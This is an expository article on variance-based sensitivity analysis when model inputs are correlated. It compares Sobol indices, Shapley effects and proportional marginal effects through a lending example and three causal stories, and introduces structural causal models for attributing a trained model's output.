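# Variance-based sensitivity analysis and causal attribution when inputs are dependent

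## Sobol indices, causal models and a two-input example

Variance-based sensitivity analysis is a family of methods that divide the variance of a model's output among the model's inputs. An analyst draws the inputs at random from a distribution that represents the uncertainty about them, runs the model on each draw, and estimates how much of the output's variance is associated with each input. The model may be a physical simulation or a trained neural network, since the methods require only a function that takes inputs and returns a number. The usual measures are the Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol′.

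The method is simplest when the inputs vary independently, but often they do not. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that computer experiments commonly have constraints that rule out some combinations of inputs, and that independent variables are extremely rare in observational data. Suppose a lender's model gives each loan applicant a score, and applicants with more schooling tend to have higher incomes. To say how much of the variation in scores is due to schooling and how much to income, we must decide how to treat the variation that the two inputs share. A second difficulty is that "due to" sounds causal, and the correlation between schooling and income does not show whether either causes the other, or which one does.

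Researchers have given at least four kinds of answer. Some researchers keep the dependence between the inputs, others remove it before computing anything, others imagine intervening on the real-world features, and others credit each input only with the variation it does not inherit from its causes. All of these approaches build on the indices for independent inputs, and the causal ones also need a causal model.

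Statisticians also use "sensitivity analysis" to mean checking how much a hidden common cause of a treatment and its outcome could change a causal estimate. Here the term always means dividing output variance.

### Splitting the variance of independent inputs

Take a model Y = f(X1, …, Xd) whose output has a finite variance. One can write f as a constant, plus one term for each input, plus one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term in all of them:

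Y = f_0 + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…d(X1, …, Xd)

Many splits have this form. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, selects one by requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own inputs. With two inputs, the constant f_0 is then the mean of Y. The term f_1(x1) is E[Y | X1 = x1] − f_0, which is how much the average output shifts when X1 takes the value x1, and f_2 has the same form. The interaction f_12 is the remainder, the part of the output that no sum of one-input functions can reproduce.

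Any two of these terms are uncorrelated. To see why for f_1 and f_12, hold X1 fixed and average over X2: f_1 does not move, f_12 averages to zero, and so their product averages to zero as well. The variances therefore add up:

Var(Y) = Var(f_1) + Var(f_2) + Var(f_12)

The Sobol index S_T of a set of inputs T is the variance of the corresponding term divided by Var(Y). With two inputs there are three indices, S_1, S_2 and S_12, which sum to one.

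*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces the idea behind Sobol indices to the analysis of variance (ANOVA) that Fisher and Mackenzie applied to tables of experimental results in 1923, and then to generalisations by Hoeffding in 1948, Sobol′ in 1969, and Efron and Stein in 1981. Sobol′ thought the ratios were more or less evident and that the main breakthrough of his 1990 paper was an algorithm that estimates them from model runs alone.

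The argument for uncorrelated terms needs independence, because with dependent inputs, fixing X1 also changes the distribution of X2. Owen and Prieur give an example with two normal inputs that have unit variance and correlation ρ, and the model Y = β1 X1 + β2 X2. Taking conditional averages as before gives f_1 = (β1 + ρβ2) X1 and f_2 = (β2 + ρβ1) X2, and leaves an "interaction" of −ρ(β2 X1 + β1 X2) in a model that has none. Because the terms are correlated, their variances need not sum to Var(Y). With β1 = β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the three variances sum to about 6.27, while Var(Y) is 3.2. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) states that the indices are easy to interpret when inputs are independent, because the variance decomposition is unique, and that they are harder to estimate and interpret when inputs are correlated.

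### Closed and total indices

A model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 Sobol indices, more than a million when d = 20, so analysts mostly work with two summaries.

The closed index of a set of inputs A, Var(E[Y | X_A]) / Var(Y), is the share of output variance that learning X_A removes on average. For a single input, it is the first-order index. The total index of A, E[Var(Y | X_−A)] / Var(Y), is the share of variance that remains on average when X_−A, all the inputs outside A, are known. Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, describes the same two quantities as the expected reduction in variance if an input became perfectly known, and the expected variance as long as only that input stays unknown.

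For independent inputs, the closed index of A is the sum of S_T over all sets T contained in A, and the total index is the sum over all T that share at least one input with A. The closed index therefore never exceeds the total index, and the difference comes from interactions between inputs in A and inputs outside it. Whether or not the inputs are dependent, the closed index of A and the total index of the remaining inputs sum to one.

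*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2026) describes the closed index of a single input as the tool for finding the input whose value would be most worth learning, and the total index as the tool for finding inputs that one can safely fix at an arbitrary value. Sobol′ made the second use precise by bounding the approximation error, defined as the mean squared error divided by Var(Y). He proved that fixing the inputs in A gives an error of at least the total index of A, whatever values one chooses. If the values are chosen at random, the error is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half.

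Jansen tested his estimators on a small model that can be worked out by hand. The output is Y = e^U e^V, where U and V are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances log 2 and log 2.5. The factor e^U has mean √2 and variance 2, and e^V has mean √2.5 and variance 3.75. The term for U alone is √2.5 (e^U − √2), with variance 2.5 × 2 = 5. The term for V alone is √2 (e^V − √2.5), with variance 2 × 3.75 = 7.5. The interaction is the product (e^U − √2)(e^V − √2.5), with variance 2 × 3.75 = 7.5. These three variances add up to 20, the variance of Y.

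Learning U removes 5/20 = 0.25 of the variance on average, which is U's first-order index. If V is known and U is not, (5 + 7.5)/20 = 0.625 of the variance remains on average, which is U's total index. V has a first-order index of 0.375 and a total index of 0.75. The first-order indices sum to 0.625 because they omit the interaction, which is counted twice in the total indices' sum of 1.375.

An interaction can also account for all of the variance. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example Y = W1 W2, where W1 and W2 are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first-order index of W1 is zero because knowing W1 alone does not help predict Y. Its total index is one because, once W2 is known, W1 determines Y. An analyst looking only at the joint distribution of W1 and Y would find them independent and would probably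 conclude that W1 does not matter.

### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

Nobody needs the full decomposition to compute either index. Take two independent draws of all the inputs, X and X′, and build a hybrid point that freezes some coordinates at their values in the first draw and picks the others from the second. Then

Var(Y) × closed index of A = Cov( f(X), f(X_A, X′_−A) )

Var(Y) × total index of A = ½ E[ ( f(X) − f(X′_A, X_−A) )² ]

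In the covariance formula, which goes back to Sobol′, the two model runs share only X_A. Given X_A, their outputs are independent and have the same mean, E[Y | X_A], so their covariance is Var(E[Y | X_A]). In the squared-difference formula, usually named after Jansen, the two runs share every input except those in A. Given the shared inputs, their outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so half their mean squared difference is the variance of that distribution. Averaging this variance over the shared inputs gives E[Var(Y | X_−A)].

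Gao and Zhao's product model, W1 W2, gives a quick check of the indices for W1. Holding W1 fixed and redrawing W2 gives the first-order index, Cov(W1 W2, W1 W2′) = E[W2 W2′] = 0. Redrawing W1 and holding W2 fixed gives the total index, ½ E[(W1 − W1′)² W2²] = 1.

Three model runs per trial are enough to estimate both indices of A. Sobol′ compared the sampling errors of the two formulas and suggested using the covariance form for the closed index and the squared-difference form for the total index, because each is at least as precise as the other for that index.

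The procedure depends on independence when it forms hybrid points. Owen and Prieur consider two inputs that take only the values (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). If X1 is held at 1, X2 must be 0, so redrawing X2 as 1 produces the point (1,1), which never occurs.

### The Shapley value

With interactions present, neither the first-order nor the total indices divide the variance into shares that sum to one. The Shapley value does. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in the theory of cooperative games, to divide what a team earns among its members. One needs to know v(A), the worth of every possible coalition A, with the empty coalition worth nothing. The Shapley value of member j is then

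φ_j = (1/d) Σ [ v(A ∪ {j}) − v(A) ] / C(d−1, |A|)

where the sum runs over all coalitions A that do not contain j, |A| is the size of A, and C(d−1, |A|) is the number of coalitions of that size. There is an easier way to picture it. Let the members join one at a time, record by how much the worth rises when j arrives, and average that rise over all d! orders of arrival.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties. The shares sum to the worth of the full team. Two members who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. A member who never adds anything receives nothing. If one game is the sum of two others, each member's share in it is the sum of that member's shares in the other two.

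In sensitivity analysis the members are inputs, and a coalition is worth its closed index. For independent inputs the result is very simple:

φ_j = Σ S_T / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain j

Each interaction is split equally among the inputs that take part in it. Owen and Prieur state this as a theorem and cite Owen (2014) for the proof, but it follows from the four properties. The closed index of A is the sum of S_T over all T inside A, so the game is a sum of smaller games, one for each T, in which a coalition is worth S_T if it contains all of T and zero otherwise. In each smaller game, the inputs outside T add nothing and the inputs inside T are interchangeable, so every member of T receives S_T / |T|. Adding these shares over all the smaller games gives the formula.

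In Jansen's model the interaction index is 0.375, so U receives 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 and V receives 0.5625. Each share lies between the input's first-order and total indices. This holds whenever the inputs are independent, because the first-order index omits the input's interactions and the total index counts them in full. Song and colleagues showed in 2016 that the shares are the same whether a coalition's value is its closed index or its total index, and named them Shapley effects. The definition also applies to dependent inputs, but the rule of splitting interactions equally does not.

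### Structural causal models

Everything so far follows from the function f and the distribution of the inputs, and neither shows which input causes which. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that no distribution could. For example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Answering that question requires a causal assumption that comes from outside the distribution and has its own notation.

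A structural causal model is such a notation. In the standard form, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also uses, it has one equation for each variable:

X_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j)

PA_j is the set of direct causes, or parents, of X_j, and the noise term N_j is the part of X_j's variation that does not come from those causes. The noise terms are independent of one another.

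Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, explain the parts with an example of train delays. A delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. In the simplest version the delays add up: A = N_A, B = A + N_B and C = B + N_C. The graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, here A → B → C. The noise term N_B is the delay that train B adds to the one it inherits from A.

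A do-intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant. Under do(B = 0), a dispatcher sends B off on time regardless of A, and C is late only by its own N_C. This differs from observing that B is on time, which would be evidence that A was on time too. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction with cars. Looking at the batteries of cars whose start engine is broken generally gives a different distribution from destroying the start engine of every car and then looking at the batteries.

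A counterfactual describes how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different but its noise terms had stayed the same. If A was 10 minutes late yesterday and B was 13 minutes late, then N_B was 3. Had A been on time, B would have been 3 minutes late. Many authors write such quantities as potential outcomes, where B(a) is the delay B would have had if A's delay had been a. According to the review *Causal Inference* (2025), researchers increasingly regard potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs as complementary, and can often translate between them.

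Determining counterfactuals requires more information than determining the effects of interventions. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues point out that the graph and the joint distribution together do not determine counterfactuals, because different equations can generate the same distribution. For example, let W1 and N be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The equations W2 = N and W2 = W1 N produce the same joint distribution of W1 and W2, and under any intervention on W1, W2 is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. But if W1 had taken its other value, W2 would have been unchanged under the first equation and always reversed under the second.

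Gao and Zhao introduce the term "causally independent" for variables that are statistically independent and have no causal effect on each other. The two coins meet both conditions when W2 = N. When W2 = W1 N, they are still statistically independent, but W1 has a causal effect on W2, so they are not causally independent.

When the inputs are causally independent and the output is a function of those inputs alone, observing X_A = x and setting X_A to x give the same distribution of Y. The expectation E[Y | X_A = x] inside the closed index then equals E[Y | do(X_A = x)], so the index has a causal interpretation. This equality does not hold in general when the inputs are dependent.

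### Adding a trained model to the graph

To ask causal questions about a trained model, we must include it in a causal graph. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) starts with a causal graph of the features and adds a single node for the prediction, with an arrow from every feature into it. The graph leaves out the hidden layers because only the map from features to prediction matters here. The prediction is a deterministic function of the features, so its node has no noise term, and all the randomness in the output comes from the features' noise terms.

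Saha and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a patient's recovery time from the initial condition, the treatment and the care afterwards. In the hospital, the initial condition influences both the treatment and the care, and the treatment influences the care. An ordinary network takes the three as a list of numbers and does not represent these influences. Saha and colleagues add them to the network, assuming that the causal graph has no cycles and that no unobserved variable influences two of the features.

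The addition leaves open what an intervention on a feature means. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The two normally have equal values, but one can change an input without changing the true feature. In the lending case, a clerk can type a different number into the schooling field, which changes only that input, or the applicant can go back to school, which may also change her income. To analyse the clerk's change, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program, whereas analysing the applicant's change requires knowing which features cause which.

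### The running example

The comparison of the competing measures uses one small example throughout. There are two inputs, X1 and X2, jointly normal with mean zero, unit variance and correlation 0.6. The model is

Y = X2

The model makes no use of X1, and its output has variance 1. For example, X1 could be years of schooling and X2 income on a logarithmic scale, both standardised, with a lender's score equal to X2. Similar cases are common in the literature. Owen and Prieur use a model that copies one of two correlated inputs, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use one in which the two inputs are always equal. The case is useful because the model is fully known, so any disagreement over the share of X1 must come from what people mean by a share.

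Mooij and colleagues note that a correlation can come from a causal influence in either direction, a common cause, a selection effect in how the data were collected, or a combination of these. As an example of a common cause, they suggest that land area may explain the correlation across countries between breeding storks and human births. The running example needs only three causal explanations. The noise terms and the common cause Z are independent standard normal variables.

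| Story | Equation for X1 | Equation for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | X1 = N1 | X2 = 0.6 X1 + 0.8 N2 |
| X2 causes X1 | X1 = 0.6 X2 + 0.8 N1 | X2 = N2 |
| Z causes both | X1 = √0.6 Z + √0.4 N1 | X2 = √0.6 Z + √0.4 N2 |

In the lending case, schooling may raise income, people with higher incomes may be able to afford more schooling, or wealthy parents may provide both. In the first model, the variance of X2 is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and its covariance with X1 is 0.6. The second model is the first with X1 and X2 exchanged. In the third, Z contributes 0.6 to each variance and 0.6 to the covariance. All three models produce the same bivariate normal distribution, so we cannot distinguish them using data on X1 and X2 alone.

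*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that in a linear model of two variables, the direction of the effect can be recovered from the data if the variables are non-normal, but not if they are normal. With normal inputs, no sample of X1, X2 and Y, however large, would help choose between the three stories.

The three stories still imply different outcomes if an input changes. Take an applicant with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, whose score is 1. In the first story, her noise term is N2 = (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. Had her schooling been average (X1 = 0), her income, and therefore her score, would have been 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the other two stories, her schooling does not affect her income, so her score would have stayed at 1.

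## Indices that keep the dependence between inputs

The simplest response to dependent inputs is to leave the definitions alone. The closed and total indices make sense for any joint distribution of the inputs, because they rest only on the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) + E[Var(Y | X_S)]

The law of total variance does not require independent inputs. An analyst can therefore measure an input's importance by how much learning its value reduces the output's variance on average, with all correlations between inputs left in place.

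### Importance as information

The best argument for this view is that the closed index has an exact meaning in terms of prediction. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) starts from the fact that E[Y | X_S] has the lowest mean squared error of any prediction of Y from X_S, and that this error is E[Var(Y | X_S)]. The closed index is therefore the share of mean squared error that learning X_S removes. In the lending example, someone who predicts scores without any information has a mean squared error of 1. If he learns an applicant's schooling, X1, his best prediction is 0.6 X1 and his error falls to 0.64. The closed index of schooling is therefore 0.36, even though the lender's formula leaves schooling out.

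Iooss and Prieur, in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use the standard names for the two main practical aims. Factor prioritisation means finding the input whose value is most worth learning, and factor fixing means finding inputs that can safely be held constant.

An index used to prioritise which inputs to measure should account for the correlations between them. Suppose an engineer can measure only one more parameter. If two parameters tend to move together, measuring one also reduces uncertainty about the other, and an index that ignored this would understate the value of the measurement. Computing indices that keep the dependence requires the model and the joint distribution of the inputs, but no causal graph, and never requires running the model on a combination of inputs that cannot occur.

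Dependence makes both aims harder to state. Iooss and Prieur point out that one cannot change the variance of one input without affecting the inputs correlated with it. They take fixing an input to mean drawing the others from their conditional distribution given the fixed value, then averaging over the possible fixed values.

### What goes wrong with the shares

In the running example, Y = X2 and the inputs have correlation 0.6. The indices are:

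| Input | Closed index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (unused) | 0.36 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Sum | 1.36 | 0.64 |

X1 has a total index of zero because no variance remains once X2 is known. X2 has a total index of 0.64 because that is the variance of X2 given X1.

With independent inputs, the first-order indices sum to at most 1, the total indices sum to at least 1, and no input's closed index exceeds its total index. Here all three rules fail, because either input alone can account for the same 0.36 of the variance, so both closed indices include it and neither total index does. Some authors call the closed index the full first-order index and the total index the independent total index, when they use a method that transforms the inputs, in a chosen order, into independent ones.

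In an example from Cho and Joseph, Y = X1 + X2 and both inputs are standard normal. Each input has a total index of 0.5 if the two are independent, but zero if they are perfectly correlated, because either one alone then determines the output.

Using total indices to decide which inputs to fix is dangerous when the inputs are dependent. With independent inputs, the total index of a group is at most the sum of its members' total indices, so it is safe to screen inputs one at a time. With a correlation of ρ, each input in Y = X1 + X2 has a total index of (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.005 when ρ = 0.99. An analyst might fix both inputs because these indices are small, but that would fix the whole output, since their joint total index is 1.

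### The total index as an approximation error

The total index has a clear meaning even when it is no longer a share of anything. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, ask how well the model can be approximated without the inputs in A. The best approximation in mean square is E[Y | X_−A], and its error is E[Var(Y | X_−A)]. Dividing this error by Var(Y) gives the total index of A. The argument does not require the inputs to be independent.

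On this reading, the index of zero for schooling means that one can reproduce the lender's scores exactly without it, and the 0.64 for income means that the best reconstruction from schooling alone misses 64% of the variance. This also explains why the two nearly identical inputs above both have small indices. One can drop either input with little loss because the other provides nearly the same information, but dropping both loses that information.

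Fixing an input is usually a less accurate approximation than the conditional mean. Hart and Gremaud let the analyst replace X_A with any function of the remaining inputs, the simplest being a constant, and prove that the relative error is at least the total index of A. Dependence can reduce this error if the replacement uses it. If the lender's analyst sets everyone's income to the average, the model returns 0 for every applicant and the relative error is 1. If she fills in 0.6 X1 instead, the error is 0.64, which equals the lower bound.

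An upper bound would be more useful, but Sobol′'s bound for randomly chosen values holds for independent inputs, and Hart and Gremaud find no comparably tight one for dependent inputs. Replacing inputs may produce combinations that are very rare under the true distribution. The total index is an average over that distribution, so it contains almost no information about the model's behaviour at those combinations. Hart and Gremaud suggest perturbing the input distribution and checking how much the total index changes.

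Engineers use the index this way. In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025) study models whose parameters become dependent through calibration, because data often constrain combinations of parameters more tightly than each one separately. Their worked example takes data from a cubic curve and models them with a straight line plus an extra term that represents doubt about the straight-line form. After Bayesian calibration, the slope of the line has a correlation of −0.94 with one of the extra term's parameters. Portone and colleagues compare the total index of the ordinary parameters with that of the extra term's parameters, and take the larger index to mark the group whose information the other group cannot supply.

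This comparison covers only two groups, since a third could confound it. With two groups, the total index of one is 1 minus the closed index of the other, so closed and total indices give the same ranking. With three inputs, the two rankings can differ sharply. Take Y = X1 + X2 + X3 with unit variances, a correlation of 0.99 between X1 and X2, and X3 independent of both. The closed index is about 0.80 for X1 and 0.20 for X3, while the total index is about 0.004 for X1 and 0.20 for X3. X1 is therefore the better input to learn but also much the safer one to drop, which a single ranking cannot show.

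### Covariance shares

A different repair keeps the idea of one term for each set of inputs. Write the output as a sum of such terms, Y = f_0 + Σ f_T. Then

Var(Y) = Cov(Y, Y) = Σ Cov(f_T, Y)

and the ratios Cov(f_T, Y) / Var(Y) sum to 1, whatever the terms are and however the inputs depend on each other. For independent inputs and the terms of Sobol′, the ratios are the ordinary Sobol indices. Li and colleagues developed indices of this kind for general models. They split each one into a structural part, which comes from the variance of the term itself, and a correlative part, which comes from its covariance with the other terms.

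Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Hart and Gremaud show this with Y = X1 + X2 for two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ. If the terms are the usual conditional averages, the indices are (1 + ρ)/2 for each input and −ρ for the interaction. With ρ = 0.6, these are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. They sum to 1, but the interaction index is not a contribution to the variance in the ordinary sense, because it is negative and the model only adds its inputs.

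Part of the trouble comes from how the terms are defined. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, build on work by Stone and Hooker and define them differently. They require each term to be uncorrelated with the terms for smaller sets of the same inputs, so f_12 is uncorrelated with f_1 and f_2, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated with each other. For Y = X1 + X2 this gives f_1 = X1, f_2 = X2 and no interaction, with indices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the running example it gives 0 for X1 and 1 for X2, because the model does not use X1 and so has no term for it.

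Shares can still be negative. Suppose the lender subtracts points for schooling, so that Y = X2 − 0.5 X1, with the correlation still at 0.6. The output has variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.65. The covariance of −0.5 X1 with Y is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the index of X1 is about −0.08 and that of X2 about 1.08. The deduction for schooling partly cancels the effect of income and makes the scores vary less than they would without it. The negative index is a sensible description of this offset, but it makes for a poor ranking. As Owen and Prieur point out, an input that the model ignores has an index of zero and so ranks above an input that the model uses but whose index is negative.

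They also object to the conditions of the theorem. Chastaing and colleagues assume that, for every way of splitting the inputs into two blocks, the joint density is at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two blocks' densities. This fails if the inputs are uniform on a triangle such as X1 ≤ X2, because part of the square is empty. It also fails for correlated normal inputs, so the theorem does not cover the examples above, although one can check their terms by hand.

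Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, largely met this second objection by proving that a unique decomposition exists under two milder conditions. One rules out inputs that are exact functions of other inputs, and the other rules out dependence arbitrarily close to exact. Two normal inputs with correlation 0.6 satisfy both. The paper also defines separate indices for the effects of interaction and of dependence.

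Computing the terms is still hard. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes it as an open problem, because the closed formulas for independent inputs have no counterpart for dependent ones. The paper uses TreeHFD, an algorithm Bénard published in 2025, to estimate the terms from a data sample with ensembles of decision trees.

### Shapley effects under dependence

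Many analysts want shares that sum to 1 and are never negative, and Shapley effects have both properties for any joint distribution of the inputs. No contribution is negative because adding an input to a coalition never lowers the coalition's closed index. Shapley effects are also well defined when some combinations of input values cannot occur, since the definition uses only conditional means.

With two inputs, the share of X1 is

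φ_1 = ½ (1 + closed index of X1 − closed index of X2)

In the running example this is ½ (1 + 0.36 − 1) = 0.18, the average of the 0.36 that X1 adds when it joins first and the 0 it adds when it joins second. X2 adds 1 when it joins first and 0.64 when it joins second, for an average of 0.82. The two inputs therefore share equally the 0.36 that either can supply.

Owen and Prieur defend the equal split with an example in which each input determines the other. If Y = 10⁶ X1 + X2 and X1 = 10⁶ X2, the two Shapley effects are equal, even though X1 has a much larger coefficient and variance. They find this reasonable because Y is a function of either input alone. They also show that replacing an input with an invertible transformation of itself, such as income with its logarithm, leaves every share unchanged.

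With two dependent inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of the closed and total indices, so it still lies between them, though the closed index may now be the larger. With three inputs, the Shapley effect can fall outside this range. Iooss and Prieur take Y = X1 + X2 X3, where X1 and X3 are correlated and X2 is independent of both. With unit variances and ρ² = 0.5, the closed and total indices of X3 are both 0.25, while its Shapley effect is about 0.29. The Shapley effect of X3 includes part of the contribution of X1, through the correlation, and part of the contribution of the product X2 X3, through the interaction, while neither Sobol index includes both.

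Practical guidance has largely settled on Shapley values for dependent inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, advise modellers to consider first how many times they can run the model and then whether the inputs can vary independently. They list Sobol indices under methods that require independent inputs and Shapley values under methods that allow dependent ones. Modellers can also avoid dependence by restricting the input ranges. In their own test case, five parameters of a material-strength model are subject to constraints, and Francom and Nachtsheim chose ranges within which every combination satisfies them, so that they could compare all the methods under the same settings.

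*Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) studies vehicle designs that an optimiser selects under uncertain preferences. Because the optimisation itself makes the design variables dependent, the study uses Shapley values as its main measure and keeps Sobol indices for comparison in an independent setting. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, apply Shapley effects to an output that is 1 if a system fails and 0 otherwise. They choose Shapley effects because, unlike Sobol indices, these can still be read as percentages when the inputs are correlated.

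The main practical difficulty is computation, because d inputs form 2^d − 1 coalitions. Iooss and Prieur replaced a test model with a statistical approximation that runs faster. An approximation fitted to 200 runs, with a predictivity coefficient of 0.98, gave accurate Shapley effects, but precision fell quickly with fewer runs. Monteiro and colleagues address problems with more than about ten inputs, using a single sample of failures and no further model runs. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) proposes an estimator that, under certain conditions, returns exactly zero for an input that is absent from the model and independent of the other inputs.

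Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, build first-order and total indices from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of statistical dependence, instead of dividing variance. They do not assume that the inputs are independent, and they construct the indices so that adding inputs to a group cannot make the group look less influential.

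### Shapley's joke

An absent input receives a Shapley effect of zero if it is independent of the others, but not in general if it is correlated with them. Critics call this "Shapley's joke". Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, illustrate it with three standard normal inputs and the model Y = X1 + X2. X3 does not appear in the model, but it has correlation ρ with X1. The Shapley effects are

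φ_1 = 1/2 − ρ²/4, φ_2 = 1/2, φ_3 = ρ²/4

With ρ = 0.6, the unused input X3 receives a share of 0.09, and X1's share falls by the same amount. As ρ approaches 1, the shares of X1 and X3 each approach a quarter. Schooling receives 0.18 in the running example for the same reason, though that example has one input fewer.

This problem arose earlier in linear regression. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed dividing a regression's explained variance among its variables by averaging each variable's contribution over the orders in which the variables can enter. This average is the Shapley value. It violates what the regression literature calls the exclusion property, which requires a variable with a zero coefficient to have zero importance.

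Cho and Joseph report a stronger version of the complaint from Verdinelli and Wasserman. If Y = X1 + X2 and the other p − 2 inputs are unused but perfectly correlated with these two, each of the p inputs receives a share of 1/p. An analyst can therefore make the important inputs look negligible by adding enough redundant ones. Cho and Joseph concede that the example is less clear than it looks, because when all the inputs are perfectly correlated, no data could show which of them the formula contains.

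None of this contradicts Shapley's properties, because X1 in the running example adds 0.36 when it joins first. Whether 0.18 is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst deciding what to measure has good reason to give schooling some credit, since it is informative about scores. But someone auditing the lender's formula would be misled, and could not discover the mistake from the Shapley effects alone. Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for fixing inputs, because a value near zero means that an input matters neither by itself nor through others. A small value does justify fixing an input, but fixing an input with a large value may also be harmless.

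The total index already identifies unused inputs, since it is zero exactly when the output is a function of the other inputs. But the total indices do not sum to 1. The critics want to divide the variance into shares that sum to 1, with a share of zero for each unused input.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues construct such a division by changing two things in the Shapley effect.

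This allocation rule defines the value of a coalition of inputs as its total index instead of its closed index. The choice doesn't affect the Shapley values, but it matters for this rule because only the total index is guaranteed to be zero for an input the model doesn't use.

They then change the weights on the orders of joining. The Shapley value gives every order the same weight. Herin and colleagues use the proportional value, an older rule from cooperative game theory, which gives each order a weight proportional to

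1 / [v(first member) × v(first two members) × … × v(all members)]

Orders that begin with low-value coalitions therefore count for more. In such orders the weak inputs join early, when they have little to add, and the strong inputs join later and collect the rest. With two inputs, the result reduces to a division in proportion to what each is worth alone:

share of X1 = v(both) × v(X1) / [v(X1) + v(X2)]

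Herin and colleagues call the shares that result from total indices proportional marginal effects.

An unused input has a total index of zero, so computing the weights requires dividing by zero. We can avoid this by replacing every zero with a small number ε, computing the shares, and taking their limit as ε goes to zero.

In the running example, X1 alone is worth 0, which is replaced by ε, X2 alone is worth 0.64, and the two together are worth 1. The order that starts with X1 has a weight proportional to 1/ε, and the order that starts with X2 has a weight proportional to 1/0.64. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the first order has weight 0.64/(0.64 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. In that order, X1 adds ε and X2 adds 1 − ε. The weighted average over both orders gives X1 a share of ε/(0.64 + ε) and X2 a share of 0.64/(0.64 + ε), so in the limit X1 receives 0 and X2 receives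 1.

Cho and Joseph give a shortcut that works whenever one group of removable inputs contains all the other such groups. It gives the inputs in that group shares of zero and divides the variance among the remaining inputs, valuing each coalition by the total index of the coalition and the removed group together. In the joke example, X3 is removed, and the total index is 0.5 for X1 and X3 together and for X2 and X3 together. X1 and X2 therefore receive half each, whatever the value of ρ.

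The two rules also differ for inputs that the model barely uses. Cho and Joseph add 0.001 X3 to the model Y = X1 + X2 and set the correlation between X1 and X3 to 0.9. The Shapley effect of X3 is 0.2028, and its proportional marginal effect is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. The proportional rule splits the joint contribution of X1 and X3 in proportion to their squared coefficients, and the correlation cancels out of that ratio.

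The new rule does not satisfy additivity, which requires a player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in each. Any rule other than Shapley's must lack at least one of his four properties.

Another weakness of the proportional rule is that it depends on telling apart nearly identical inputs, which may be almost impossible in practice. In the running example, the rule gives X1 and X2 shares of 0 and 1 at a correlation of 0.999, just as it does at 0.6. At a correlation of exactly 1, both total indices are zero, the two inputs become interchangeable, and each receives one half. The Shapley effects change continuously, from 0.499 and 0.501 at a correlation of 0.999 to one half each at 1.

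When the data are noisy, an estimated total index is rarely exactly zero, and even an unused input will appear to have a positive one unless one corrects for noise in the output. Cho and Joseph first select the inputs that seem to matter, without assuming a form for the model, and compute proportional marginal effects only for those. They prove that keeping a few unnecessary inputs does not change the true shares, as long as there is a unique smallest set of inputs that predicts the output as well as all of them do. If they select q of the p inputs, the final step needs only 2^q submodels instead of 2^p.

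Herin and colleagues suggest reading their measure alongside the Shapley effects. An auditor who sees that schooling has a proportional marginal effect of 0 and a Shapley effect of 0.18 can conclude that the lender's formula does not need schooling, but that schooling is associated with the scores through income.

Neither number depends on why the two inputs are associated, because both follow from the formula and the joint distribution, which are the same in all three causal stories. The proportional rule therefore gives 0 to X1 and 1 to X2 in every story. In the first story, another standard deviation of schooling would raise an applicant's score by 0.6, but the proportional rule still gives schooling 0. In the second, more schooling would not change her score, but its Shapley effect is still 0.18.

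## Indices that break the dependence between inputs

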